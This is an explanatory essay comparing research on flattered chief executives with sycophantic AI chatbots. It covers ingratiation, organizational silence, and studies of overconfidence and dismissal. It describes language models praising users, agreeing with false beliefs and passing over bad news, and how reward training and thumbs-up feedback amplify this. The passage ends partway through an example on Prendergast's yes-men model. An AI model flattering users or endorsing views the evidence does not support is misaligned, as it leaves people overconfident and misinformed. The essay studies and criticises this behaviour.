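# What research on flattered executives predicts about sycophantic AI advisors

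## Flattery, agreement and missing bad news

People with power over others tend to hear a lot of praise and agreement and little bad news. Organizational researchers have studied this mostly among business executives, asking why employees flatter the boss or keep quiet, and how this affects the boss. Chatbots also tend to praise and agree with the people who consult them. They run on large language models, AI systems that write text in reply to a user's message, and people now ask them about work, money and their private lives. One prediction is that chatbots will affect everybody the way flatterers affect executives. Whether the research on executives supports this prediction depends on how alike the two kinds of flattery are, and comparing them requires careful definitions.

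### Ingratiation

Much of the modern research goes back to the psychologist Edward Jones's 1964 book *Ingratiation*. Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make another person like you, usually someone who controls something you want. Its two core forms are flattery, which is praise that exaggerates what the speaker thinks of the other person, and opinion conformity, which is expressing more agreement with someone's view than one holds. Some researchers also count favours and self-promotion. Park, Westphal and Stern left both out of *Set up for a Fall* (2011), the main study of flattered chief executives, partly because it was less clear why either would make an executive overconfident. They regard opinion conformity as indirect flattery, since agreeing with someone's opinion also endorses their judgement.

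An act is ingratiation if its motive is to gain something from the person it pleases. *Ingratiation*, an encyclopedia entry by the psychologist Roos Vonk, gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam in the hope of borrowing the friend's car. Flatterers typically have lower status than their targets, because people generally want things from those with more power. The motive need not be conscious. Jones described exchanges in which neither side sees it. The flatterer comes away feeling that the two of them get on well, the target enjoys the praise, and neither has much reason to question the exchange. Vonk adds that onlookers tend to notice the motive quickly.

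### Praise, agreement and silence

Suppose a product's sales have fallen for three quarters. Its manager suspects that the price is too high and asks a subordinate whether a price cut would reverse the decline. The subordinate reads the customer complaints and knows that buyers are returning the product because the battery dies within a month, but the manager doesn't know this.

The subordinate might praise the manager's feel for the market, agree that price is the problem while privately doubting it, or say nothing about the battery. A nervous employee may well do all three at once, but each can happen without the others. "You know this market better than anyone, but I don't think it's the price" is praise without agreement. A curt "agreed, cut it" contains no praise. And a subordinate who honestly answers every question about price can still leave the manager unaware of the battery.

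Silence is the hardest of these to spot, because every sentence the manager hears may be true. Jones held that flattery and opinion conformity typically involve selective omissions, which convey "the truth but not the whole truth". Park and colleagues interviewed a manager who had congratulated a chief executive on leading the company through a difficult period. Industry conditions were also improving and could have been the main reason for the turnaround, "but I didn't mention that", the manager said.

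Employees withhold bad news even when they aren't flattering their managers. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to the widespread withholding of information about potential problems, and argued that powerful forces in many organizations cause it. *Can we talk?* (2021), a survey of healthcare employees, concerns the "hierarchical mum effect", subordinates' reluctance to share bad news with their supervisors. Managers contribute to this reluctance. According to NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they may avoid information that suggests weakness or error, and they regard criticism as less accurate when it comes from subordinates. A subordinate who has seen a manager dismiss one complaint has some reason not to raise another.

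Suppose the manager instead gives a chatbot the sales figures and the plan for a price cut. The reply may open by calling the plan sharp and well reasoned, which praises the work rather than the manager. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) separate praise of the person ("You're brilliant") from praise of the process ("You thought through this carefully") and of the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). Outcome praise dominated in all four models they tested, so a manager on guard against personal compliments could easily miss it. The chatbot may also agree that price is the problem, even though it would have offered a different explanation if the manager had only asked what the figures showed.

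A chatbot's reply may lack bad news because the model left it out or because the model never had it. If the manager pastes in a spreadsheet with a column of returns and the reply passes over it, the chatbot has left out much the same thing as the subordinate did. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count omitting relevant concerns among the ways a model can endorse a claim it ought to challenge. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, similarly argue that advice can work as an implicit endorsement if it never questions how the user has framed the problem. But perhaps the manager never had the returns data to paste. In that case even the most candid model could not mention the battery, which the subordinate knew about. At best it could ask whether customers had complained.

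The usual name for the chatbot's behaviour is AI sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to praise or agree with a user more than the evidence supports. Agreeing that the price is too high isn't sycophantic if the price really is too high. Silence counts as sycophancy only when it leaves an unsupported view unchallenged. Researchers have used the word in both narrower and wider senses. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives as the popular definition Sharma and colleagues', which covers answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. Cheng and colleagues use "social sycophancy" to mean affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do that while contradicting the user, for instance by telling someone who confesses to a mistake that they did nothing wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that other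 researchers have measured support for a user's existing political views. Two experiments on "sycophancy" may therefore have tested rather different things.

Among executives' colleagues, praise and agreement may well have a common source. Park and colleagues asked managers and directors how often they had exaggerated a compliment to a chief executive or overstated a shared opinion, and the answers were correlated closely enough that the researchers treated them as a single measure. Inside language models, the two can be changed separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple sums and facts about which the user was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. For each behaviour, they computed the average difference in the models' internal activity between replies that showed it and replies that didn't. Adding the pattern for praise back into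 a model made it praise more but hardly changed its agreement with false claims. When they added the pattern for sycophantic agreement instead, the model agreed with more false claims and praised about as much as before. Most of the material was artificial, with praise as crude as "You are fantastic", but the separation also held in free-form conversations of several turns.

Chief executives in the 2011 study received praise and agreement together, so we can't tell from the data which of the two did the harm. That makes the findings harder to apply to chatbots, because a developer could remove one and leave the other in place.

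### How a language model comes to flatter

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and they train a second program, the reward model, to predict those picks. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with the user, the reward model will score agreement highly and the language model will agree more often, even if nobody intends it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed mathematically that, under light training pressure, agreement with a user's false belief increases when agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. They then took prompts that contained a user's mistake, generated 64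 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

Evidence on how strongly people prefer agreement is mixed. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, found only a modest lean toward agreement in three large collections of human comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer in a pair more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and the lean was often largest where the user was right. It also depended on who was judging. Where the user had made an invalid moral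 or interpersonal claim, visitors to an open comparison site favoured agreement by 23 points, while annotators in a five-country project leaned slightly against it.

Pressure to agree can also come from AI models, which developers can use as judges. When the Meta team asked one to write a marking scheme for "supportiveness", the scheme rewarded answers that "validate their views". The team trained a small model on twenty such schemes, one at a time, all for values the team expected to encourage sycophancy. This produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on schemes for the opposite values. Placing a short profile of the user just before the question added about seven points on average across 14 finished models.

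The best-known case outside the laboratory did involve ratings from users. In April 2025 OpenAI released and then rolled back an update that made GPT-4o conspicuously sycophantic. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, described a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. In a passage that Willison (2025) highlighted, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal.

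### Overconfidence and isolation

Overconfidence is having more confidence in one's judgement than one's accuracy or ability supports. It is hard to measure in chief executives because there is no set of correct answers in corporate strategy to check their judgement against. Park and colleagues instead measured self-enhancement, which means rating one's own ability higher than others rate it. They compared chief executives' ratings of their own strategic judgement and leadership with the ratings that other managers and directors gave them, and treated a positive gap as essentially the same thing as overconfidence. However, a gap could also appear because an executive really is better than colleagues think, and an overconfident executive would show no gap if colleagues had all come to share the inflated view.

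Epistemic isolation is a lack of contact with the evidence and people that would correct one's beliefs. It describes a person's circumstances, not their state of mind, so it can occur without overconfidence. The manager who never hears about the battery is isolated from that fact even if they doubt the price theory. Overconfidence can also occur without isolation, as when a manager has the complaints file on the desk but is too sure of the theory to open it. Praise most obviously affects confidence, while silence most obviously affects isolation. Agreement plausibly increases both, because it makes the manager surer and takes up a conversation in which somebody might have objected. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about chatbots in *Alignment Without Understanding*, suggesting that sycophantic replies may reinforce what a user already believes and leave fewer opportunities for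 correction.

### From executives to chatbot users

AI flattery may give ordinary users the isolation long attributed to powerful people. People flatter when they have something to gain. Park and colleagues argue that managers and directors have the most reason to flatter high-status chief executives, who can help them get board seats, jobs and higher pay. A junior clerk can offer little of that, but a chatbot may agree with the clerk as readily as with the chief executive. A further question is whether AI flattery damages decisions more when powerful people are the ones asking. Their mistakes affect more people, and their staff may already agree with them, but they may also have advisers whose job is to check what the chatbot told them.

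The executive research cannot settle either question by analogy, partly because chatbots differ from human flatterers and have no careers to advance. Du and colleagues point out that skilled human sycophants steer conversations towards topics that invite praise, whereas chatbots mostly react to a stance the user has already revealed. Chatbots also give in more readily, offering a counter-argument and then dropping it when the user pushes back. It is hard to say whether these differences make users trust a chatbot's agreement more or less. Users who see no ulterior motive have less reason to be suspicious, but they may stop taking that agreement seriously after watching the chatbot reverse itself repeatedly.

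Park and colleagues offer several reasons why executives believe flattery, and two of these depend on who flatters them. The compliments come from other senior managers and directors, who count as experts, and from so many of them that they look like a consensus. Someone alone with a chatbot hears from one source, and may also have a spouse or a colleague with nothing to gain from being nice. Other parts of the psychology probably do apply to chatbots. Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people even when they recognised that it was insincere.

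Human flattery often happens in meetings or at social gatherings, where bystanders can see it and sometimes ridicule it. Conversations with a chatbot usually have no bystanders, who according to Vonk recognise ingratiation more quickly than the target does.

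## What happened to chief executives who were flattered

Most researchers who study ingratiation have asked how it benefits the flatterer, such as through promotions, pay rises and better evaluations. Park and colleagues studied its effects on the person being flattered, following several hundred American chief executives from 2001 to 2007. Those who received more praise and agreement had a higher opinion of their own abilities and were slower to change a failing strategy. Their firms tended to keep performing poorly, and they became more likely to lose their jobs.

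### Who took part and what they reported

In January 2001 the researchers sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 public companies, picked at random from US industrial and service firms with more than $100 million in sales. They skipped anyone who had held the job for less than a year, because a newcomer might not yet feel responsible for the firm's strategy. They received 572 replies and analyzed 451. The other chief executives who replied either had left within three years, too soon to trace any later effects, or had too few outside directors (board members who don't work for the company) who answered questions about turnover.

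The researchers measured how much flattery each executive received by asking the people who might have flattered them. These were the outside directors of every company where the executive sat on the board, and the top managers, at the same firm or elsewhere, who had talked with the executive in the past year. Of the 7,683 people they approached, 3,135 replied.

On average, respondents said that in the previous twelve months they had given the executive 3.64 compliments that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight on a strategic issue, and had agreed 3.31 times with a strategic view they didn't completely share. Each respondent therefore did each of these about once a quarter. The researchers had approached roughly 13 potential flatterers for every executive who replied, so if the people who didn't answer behaved like those who did, a typical executive heard about one exaggerated compliment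 a week.

People might well under-report their own flattery, so the researchers also asked the executives how often each colleague had complimented them. The two sets of answers agreed closely, which is surprising because the executives were asked about all compliments on their insight and the flatterers only about exaggerated ones. Either nearly every compliment was an exaggeration, or people read the questions more loosely than they were worded.

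The measure of self-enhancement used five questions about how the executive's strategic judgement and leadership compared with those of other chief executives. Executives and their colleagues answered the same questions on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". On average, the executives rated themselves higher than their colleagues rated them.

The researchers measured each firm's strategy over the two years after the survey by tracking its spending on advertising, research, plant and overheads, its debt, and the range of markets it sold in. A firm showed strategic persistence if these figures barely changed after a year of poor performance. The researchers judged performance relative to the firm's industry, using stock returns, return on assets and market value relative to book value.

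### From status to dismissal

Executives with high standing in the business world received more flattery, especially from colleagues with lower standing. The researchers judged standing by factors such as board seats, elite degrees and membership of exclusive clubs.

Flattering a chief executive can help a manager win board seats. In *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, Westphal and Stern (2006) studied flattery, agreement and personal favours among managers at Forbes 500 companies. Compared with an average manager, one who challenged the chief executive one time fewer over a year, gave two more compliments and did one more favour was 64% more likely to win a seat on another company's board where the chief executive was a director. This advantage came through the chief executive's recommendation. It disappeared on boards to which the chief executive had no connection, so it is hard to attribute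 to flatterers simply being better candidates.

In the 2011 study, executives who received more flattery scored higher on self-enhancement. When their firms did badly, the executives with high scores changed strategy less. Park and colleagues suggest that an executive who is sure of their judgement will tend to blame a bad year on the industry, or on junior managers who carried out the plan poorly. Such an executive may also expect to fix poor execution without changing the plan. All but two of the executives said they felt at least some ownership of the current strategy.

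Firms that changed less later performed worse, and poor performance made dismissal more likely. High status usually protected a chief executive from dismissal, but bad results weakened that protection.

Park and colleagues put the eventual rise in the likelihood of dismissal at 64% for an executive who receives one standard deviation more flattery than average. The figure applies only to firms whose performance is at least one standard deviation below the mean, which would be roughly the worst sixth if performance follows a bell curve. The increase is relative, so if 5 in every 100 executives at such firms would otherwise have lost their jobs, about 8 would. The 64% for board seats is a separate figure that matches by coincidence.

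The simple correlations behind these results are modest. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relationship.

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Chief executive's status and flattery received | 0.31 |
| Flattery received and self-enhancement | 0.24 |
| Self-enhancement and change in strategy | −0.26 |
| Flattery received and change in strategy | −0.29 |
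| Flattery received and colleagues' rating of the chief executive | −0.03 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in flattery account for about 6% of the variation in self-enhancement among chief executives.

### Why executives believed the praise

An executive who treated every compliment as a bid for favour would gain little confidence from flattery. Park and colleagues draw on earlier psychology to explain why most people aren't suspicious enough, though they didn't measure how suspicious the executives were. People are slower than onlookers to see the motive behind flattery aimed at them. They also examine a pleasant message about themselves less critically and search their memories for things that confirm it. One manager recalled telling a chief executive "you've got great judgment when it comes to strategy". An executive who hears this may remember an acquisition that worked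 and overlook one that failed.

Flattery also works better when the flatterer seems to know the subject. Chief executives have some reason to trust the opinions of other large companies' top managers and directors, who have experience of running such companies. They tend to respect journalists' opinions less. Favourable press coverage also appeared to make executives persist with their strategies, but that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for colleagues' flattery.

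People also question a message less if they have already heard it from others, which psychologists call the consensus heuristic. They tend to overestimate how representative those others are, especially when the message is flattering. An executive who hears the same compliment from ten directors may conclude that the whole business world agrees, even though all ten may be giving it because they want the same board seat.

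Park and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. Their results were the same whether they used the average flattery per person or the total from everyone, but they didn't compare ten compliments from ten people with ten from one person. That comparison would be more relevant to chatbots, because a chatbot can repeat a compliment indefinitely.

Senior flatterers are often skilled. Some begin by mentioning a political party or religious organisation that both people belong to, and others disguise a compliment as a request for advice. The University of Michigan has described a survey by Westphal and Shani in which directors who won board appointments were more likely to have prepared for meetings by thinking about what they had in common with the other person. Among firms that were doing badly in the 2011 study, more sophisticated flattery was more strongly linked to strategic persistence.

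The evidence is less clear on whether flattery works on people who see through it. Mays reports in *Corporate Sweet Talk* that Stern and Westphal found flattery led to board seats only if the target didn't recognise the motive. But Park and colleagues cite evidence that compliments can have some influence even when the target suspects they are insincere. Both could be true, since a person can enjoy a compliment, and perhaps half believe it, without rewarding whoever gave it.

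Executives also have few reliable ways to check what they hear, because a firm's profits depend on its industry and the wider economy as well as on its leader. Praise is sometimes accurate. Milian and Smith (2017) studied earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with financial analysts. The analysts praised management on more than half of the calls, and the amount of praise closely followed how good the news was. An executive who ignored all praise would lose some useful information.

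### Bad news still reached them

Executives who received a lot of flattery got negative information about as often as those who received little. Park and colleagues measured this by asking how many times in the past year colleagues had given the executive information about the firm's performance, the progress of its strategy, competitors, industry conditions, and what outsiders such as investors thought of the leadership. The link between flattery and persistence remained after they controlled for these counts, so a lack of bad news does not seem to explain it.

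A lack of bad news doesn't seem to explain the result, because the flattered executives were overconfident without being isolated, at least from the people in the survey. If chatbots have a similar effect, making them list every weakness in a plan may not be enough. A user who has just read that they are an excellent strategist could read the list and still decide the problems are minor.

Still, the researchers counted how often bad news arrived, not how serious it was. Ten mild warnings about a competitor would have scored higher than one clear statement that the main product was failing. They also asked only directors and top managers. A junior engineer who knew about the failing product and kept quiet would not have shown up in the data.

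### Flatterers from outside the firm

According to Park and colleagues, the effects of flattery depended mainly on managers and directors at other firms. Subordinates also flatter, but they were a small share of the potential flatterers for most executives in the study, and the results held with or without them. A 2012 summary by the Kellogg School of Management, where Stern taught, instead describes a pattern that begins with subordinates praising their boss.

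Flattery can therefore affect a chief executive even when it comes from someone who doesn't work for them. This makes it a little easier to compare the flatterers with chatbots, which aren't on the executive's staff either. But the outsiders in the study could hope for a board recommendation in return.

In Henretty's *Mirror, mirror*, Stern advises senior people not to rely only on advisers who depend on them. His example is a president consulting former presidents, who know the job and need nothing from the current one. Choosing advisers from outside the firm does not guarantee this independence.

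Outside directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, but they may have got their seats by being agreeable. Westphal and Stern (2007), in *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)*, surveyed 760 outside directors about how they gained further appointments. According to a summary titled *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence*, the most efficient method was to flatter directors who controlled access to seats and to avoid monitoring or controlling management's decisions. If boards choose their members this way, an executive who asks the board for a second opinion may hear more agreement.

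### How far to trust the findings

The main weakness of the 2011 study is that nobody assigned flattery at random. A successful deal could bring an executive both praise and greater confidence, and a confident executive might attract more flattery. Self-enhancement was somewhat higher at firms that had recently done well. The researchers had two consecutive years of self-ratings for 313 executives, and their results changed little when they controlled for earlier self-enhancement. Controlling for narcissism made no difference either. These checks make it less likely that confidence came first, but they can't rule out an event during the year that increased both flattery and confidence.

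Another possible problem is that the people who rated the executives were also the people who flattered them. Someone with a low opinion of an executive has to exaggerate more to compliment them. The same person will also give the executive a low rating, which widens the gap that counts as self-enhancement. Flattery and self-enhancement could then rise together even if the executive believed none of the flattery. But colleagues privately rated flattered executives about the same as other executives (the correlation was −0.03), so the wider gaps must have come mostly from the executives' ratings of themselves.

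Park and colleagues analysed the links together using structural equation modelling, a method for checking whether a proposed set of relationships is consistent with the data. Their model fitted well, but that doesn't prove that one thing causes the next, and a different set of relationships might fit just as well.

The correlations give some reason to think that self-enhancement is only part of the explanation. If flattery discouraged change purely by raising self-enhancement, the correlation between flattery and change would be about 0.24 × −0.26, or −0.06. The actual correlation is −0.29. This calculation is crude and ignores the difference between firms that were doing well and those doing badly. But the gap is large, and the published model has no direct path from flattery to strategic change that might have accounted for it. Perhaps agreement made executives surer of the strategy without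 changing their opinion of their own ability. That would matter for chatbots, which mostly praise the user's work rather than the user.

The researchers also used one-tailed tests for their predictions, which look for an effect only in the expected direction and so require weaker evidence. The choice makes little difference here. The evidence for the main links was far stronger than either test requires, and even the weakest result, the indirect path from flattery to dismissal, would have passed the stricter two-tailed test at the usual threshold.

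All the firms were American, and Park and colleagues say the findings may not apply in cultures where people are less inclined to overrate themselves. The closest evidence from elsewhere is *Can the media breed CEO overconfidence?*, in which Ji, Zhou and Guo (2021) examined 1,492 listed Chinese companies. They found that chief executives who received more media coverage were more overconfident, though the relationship was weaker where Confucian influence was stronger. This fits the idea that public attention can inflate a leader's confidence, but the study didn't test private flattery.

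No other team appears to have repeated the 2011 study with a new group of chief executives, and Westphal is an author of nearly all the research on flattery among executives described here. This matters more because outsiders often can't easily check published results in this field. Bergh and colleagues (2017), in *Is there a credibility crisis in strategic management research?*, tried to reproduce the findings of 88 articles from a leading strategy journal, and about 70% of the articles didn't disclose enough data for an independent test. Park and colleagues published the 2011 study in a different journal and printed their full table of correlations.

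Experiments on a different question give some independent support to the idea that flattery is easier to see through from the outside. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports thirteen studies, with 4,612 participants in total, of how observers judge leaders who do favours for flatterers. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery, and thought the leader less competent as a result. The studies did not test whether flattery made the leaders overconfident.

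### Flatterers who resent the boss

Flattery can also change how the flatterer feels about the target. Keeves, Westphal and McDonald (2017), in *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife*, surveyed chief executives, their top managers and the journalists who talked to them. Managers who flattered their chief executive more also tended to resent him or her more, and resentful managers were more likely to criticise their boss to journalists.

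In the LSE Business Review, the researchers suggest that flattering the chief executive damages managers' self-respect. It requires some pretence, means admitting that they depend on the boss, and conflicts with their wish to succeed through talent and hard work. Managers then blame the chief executive for making them behave this way. Talking to a journalist gives them a chance to get even, often anonymously. The criticism could be subtle, such as a remark quoted in Becker's Hospital Review that the "board is picking up the slack".

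The reported effects are very large. According to Quartz, among 3,895 pairs of chief executives and managers, one standard deviation more flattery went with a rise in resentment of 1.5 to 2 points on a five-point scale, which is close to half the possible range. That increase nearly doubled managers' criticism to journalists. Resentment may also cause some of the flattery, because a manager who already dislikes the boss has a good reason to hide it with compliments.

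Managers' resentment of the chief executive they flattered was stronger when the manager was a white man and the chief executive was a woman or belonged to a racial minority. It was weaker between friends and at successful companies, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Dark Side of Flattery*. Managers who only watched colleagues flatter the chief executive also tended to become resentful, particularly if they saw the flattery rewarded.

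Chief executives may not know about any of this. Journalists usually withhold their sources' names, and chief executives have little reason to suspect a manager who often compliments them. In the 2011 study, flattered executives heard about as much bad news about their firms as other executives did. But they could still badly overestimate their managers' support, since a manager might agree with every strategic decision and later argue for replacing the boss.

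## Overconfidence and missing bad news at the top

The flattered executives in the 2011 study overrated their own judgement and held on to failing strategies. Finance researchers have tried to estimate what overconfidence costs, mostly by studying takeovers, where the stock market reacts within days. Psychologists, management researchers and economists have separately studied why bad news so often fails to reach the boss.

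### Paying too much for other companies

A company that buys another usually pays a premium over the market value of the target's shares before the bid. In *Explaining the Premiums Paid for Large Acquisitions* (1997), Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick asked whether hubris, or exaggerated self-confidence, makes some premiums so large. They studied 106 large acquisitions and looked for three signs of hubris in the buyer's chief executive: recent success at the firm, recent praise in the press, and pay far above that of the next-highest-paid executive, which they took as a sign of self-importance. All three were associated with higher premiums. *Toads and acquisitions* (2008), a blog post by a former colleague of Hayward's, reports that the premium rose with each highly favourable article about the chief executive.

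The relationship was stronger when many directors worked for the company or the chief executive also chaired the board, which left the board poorly placed to object. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and they lost more when the signs of hubris were stronger and the premium was higher.

Press praise is the closest thing in this research to flattery, but Hayward and Hambrick never observed what the executives thought of themselves. An executive with glowing coverage might be better at running companies, and so have good reason to pay more to acquire one. The shareholders' losses count against this explanation, but we can't tell from them whether the praise caused the confidence.

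### Reading confidence from stock options

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred chief executives' confidence from what the executives did with their own money. Companies often pay executives partly in stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. An option typically lasts ten years. After about four years, the executive can use it to buy a share, sell the share and keep the difference.

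An ordinary investor who owned such an option would have good reason to wait, since the share might rise further. But executives can't sell the option or legally bet against their own company's shares, and their pay and future job prospects depend on the same company. A cautious executive should therefore cash in once the share price has risen far enough and put the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they instead kept an option until its final year, even though the share price was well above the fixed price. The median option held that long was for a share trading 253% above the fixed price, equivalent to the right to buy a share worth about $35 for $10.

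*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) uses this measure and two related ones to study how companies invest. It starts with a simple model. Suppose a chief executive overestimates the return on every project by 25%. A project that will return 80 cents per dollar spent then appears to break even, because 0.80 × 1.25 = 1. With enough cash, the executive will keep investing until the last dollar spent returns only 80 cents, whereas an executive who judged returns accurately would stop when it returned a dollar. The overconfident executive also thinks investors undervalue the company, and so dislikes selling new shares to raise money. Investment therefore depends heavily on how much cash the company has.

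Data from 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994 fitted this prediction. When cash flow rose by a dollar, overconfident executives increased investment by about 23 cents more than their peers. Among the firms most dependent on selling shares to raise money, the gap was about 50 cents.

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, studied takeovers by 394 of these large companies. Overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in 16% of the years studied, compared with 11% for other chief executives. Their odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher. Colgate-Palmolive had one chief executive of each kind. Keith Crane never held an option to expiry and made no acquisitions in four years. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some options until their final year and made four acquisitions in eleven years.

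Investors also disliked the overconfident executives' deals more. Over the three days around a bid, the buyer's shares fell by 0.90% relative to the market if the chief executive was overconfident and by 0.12% otherwise. The gap grew to more than one percentage point once Malmendier and Tate controlled for differences between the firms and the deals. By their estimate, about 11% of chief executives were responsible for a little under half of the money that buyers' shareholders lost around bids.

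Three days of trading can't show how a merger eventually turned out, but the comparison is still informative if investors judge both groups' deals equally well.

Inside information and a taste for risk could also lead executives to hold options too long, but both seem to fit the evidence less well than overconfidence. If executives held on because they knew something good about the company that investors didn't, waiting should have made them money. On average, though, they would have done at least as well by cashing in a year earlier and buying an index fund. The extra acquisitions also came mainly from executives who lost money by waiting, although the difference between them and those who gained could be due to chance. A taste for risk might lead someone to hold options and buy companies, but it wouldn't explain why overconfident executives preferred to pay for deals in cash rather than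 shares. Malmendier and Tate also got similar results when they classed executives by how often the business press called them "confident" or "optimistic" rather than "cautious" or "steady".

This makes overconfidence the most plausible reading, but how far the results apply to flattery is less clear. Malmendier and Tate designed their main measure to identify a lasting trait, and they didn't ask where it came from. Compliments might raise an executive's confidence for a few months, but nobody has shown that a temporary rise is as harmful as a lifelong habit of overrating oneself. *The dark and bright sides of hubris*, a review of the concept in management research, also notes that researchers have used many different constructs. A measure based on holding share options too long could easily identify different people from one based on rating oneself higher than one's colleagues do.

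Companies usually try to make executives act in shareholders' interests by paying them in shares and options. Malmendier and Tate doubt that this helps with overconfident executives, because they already believe their acquisitions are good for shareholders. They recommend more active boards, or limits on how freely an executive can spend the firm's cash.

### Where overconfidence helps

The same option-based measure has also produced evidence in favour of overconfident leaders. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011) studied large listed American firms from 1980 to 1994 and found that those with overconfident chief executives had more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The link was stronger in more competitive industries. It also appeared when they compared different periods within the same firm, so it wasn't only that innovative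 firms hire confident people.

David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh studied a later period, 1993 to 2003, in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012). Overconfident executives spent more on research and got more patents and citations from a given research budget. Their companies' share prices were more volatile. The advantage in innovation appeared only in industries where innovation was already common.

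One explanation is that most managers are too cautious. A manager can lose their job over a failed project, while shareholders, who invest in many companies, can absorb a few failures if one project succeeds. A manager who underestimates the chance of failure may therefore choose roughly what shareholders want. Malmendier and Tate accept that overconfidence may create value this way, but they don't think it does in mergers.

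Whether extra confidence helps or hurts depends on the decision. It may help when a firm is deciding whether to try something new, and hurt when an executive is bidding for a company that others have already priced. The 2011 flattery study looked at a third decision, whether to abandon a strategy after poor results, and confidence seems to have hurt there. Patents also don't measure profit, since a firm can have many well-cited patents and still have spent too much getting them.

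### Why people keep bad news to themselves

People dislike giving bad news even to strangers. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) named this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, participants learned of a telephone message containing either good or bad news for someone who had not yet arrived. They passed on the good news more readily. The recipient had no power over the participants, and the news wasn't the participants' fault, so fear of punishment can't have been the whole reason.

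Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often said they feared being seen in a bad light, for instance as a troublemaker, and damaging relationships they valued as a result. Many also thought that speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small, so the percentage is a rough guide.

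Morrison and Milliken's earlier account of organizational silence puts much of the responsibility on managers. Some managers believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. These managers tend to keep decisions at the top and set up few channels for complaints. Employees talk to one another and conclude that it isn't worth speaking up. The managers then hear few objections and may take this as confirmation that the plan is sound.

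It isn't obvious whether a taller hierarchy makes this worse. Reitzig and Maciejovsky describe two competing predictions. Some economists would expect middle managers to pass more ideas upwards when there are more bosses above them, because those bosses will catch any mistakes. Organizational psychologists expect them to pass on fewer, because they have little control over what happens next and fear a negative response. Small losses at each level would compound quickly. If each of four managers in a chain passes on a problem 80% of the time, it reaches the top only about 41% of the time.

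### Whom executives ask when results are poor

Executives can also look for information outside the chain of command, but they often seem to narrow that search when poor results give them more reason to widen it. McDonald and Westphal (2003), in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, surveyed chief executives about whom they went to for advice at other companies, and compared the answers with records of each firm's performance and strategy. When a firm did relatively badly, its chief executive sought more advice from friends and executives with similar backgrounds, and less from acquaintances and people who were different. This pattern made the firm less likely to change its strategy.

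A chief executive in trouble has reasons to prefer advice from friends. They are easier to be frank with, and they won't gossip about the firm's problems. Their agreement may also be sincere rather than flattery, because a fellow executive who has spent thirty years in the same industry can hold the same mistaken view. Their honest advice would then add very little to what the chief executive already thought.

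Something similar seems to happen inside firms. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes a study in which chief executives of poorly performing firms consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight.

McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008), in *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle*, found that chief executives were more likely to consult people with different perspectives when the board monitored them more closely, and when their pay and shareholdings tied them more closely to the firm's results. Seeking such advice was associated with better performance. Ownership and performance pay may therefore lead executives to consult a wider range of people, even if, as Malmendier and Tate argue, these incentives can't cure overconfidence in what executives do with the answers.

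### Prendergast's model of yes-men

A subordinate may also slant what they report because of how the manager checks the work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models this mathematically without assuming that anyone enjoys flattery or fears conflict.

Suppose a manager asks a worker to find something out but can't see how hard the worker tries, and the true answer may not emerge for years. The manager can still offer a bonus for a report that comes close to the manager's own rough, private estimate. This works well if the worker has no idea what the manager thinks. Careful research and the manager's estimate both tend to be near the truth, so a careful worker will usually earn the bonus more often than a lazy one. The bonus stops working well when the worker can guess the manager's opinion.

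Suppose a manager privately expects a new product to sell 100,000 units and asks an analyst for a forecast. The manager's estimates are typically off by 16,000 units and the analyst's research by 12,000 (these are standard deviations, and the errors are independent). The analyst's research suggests sales of 60,000.

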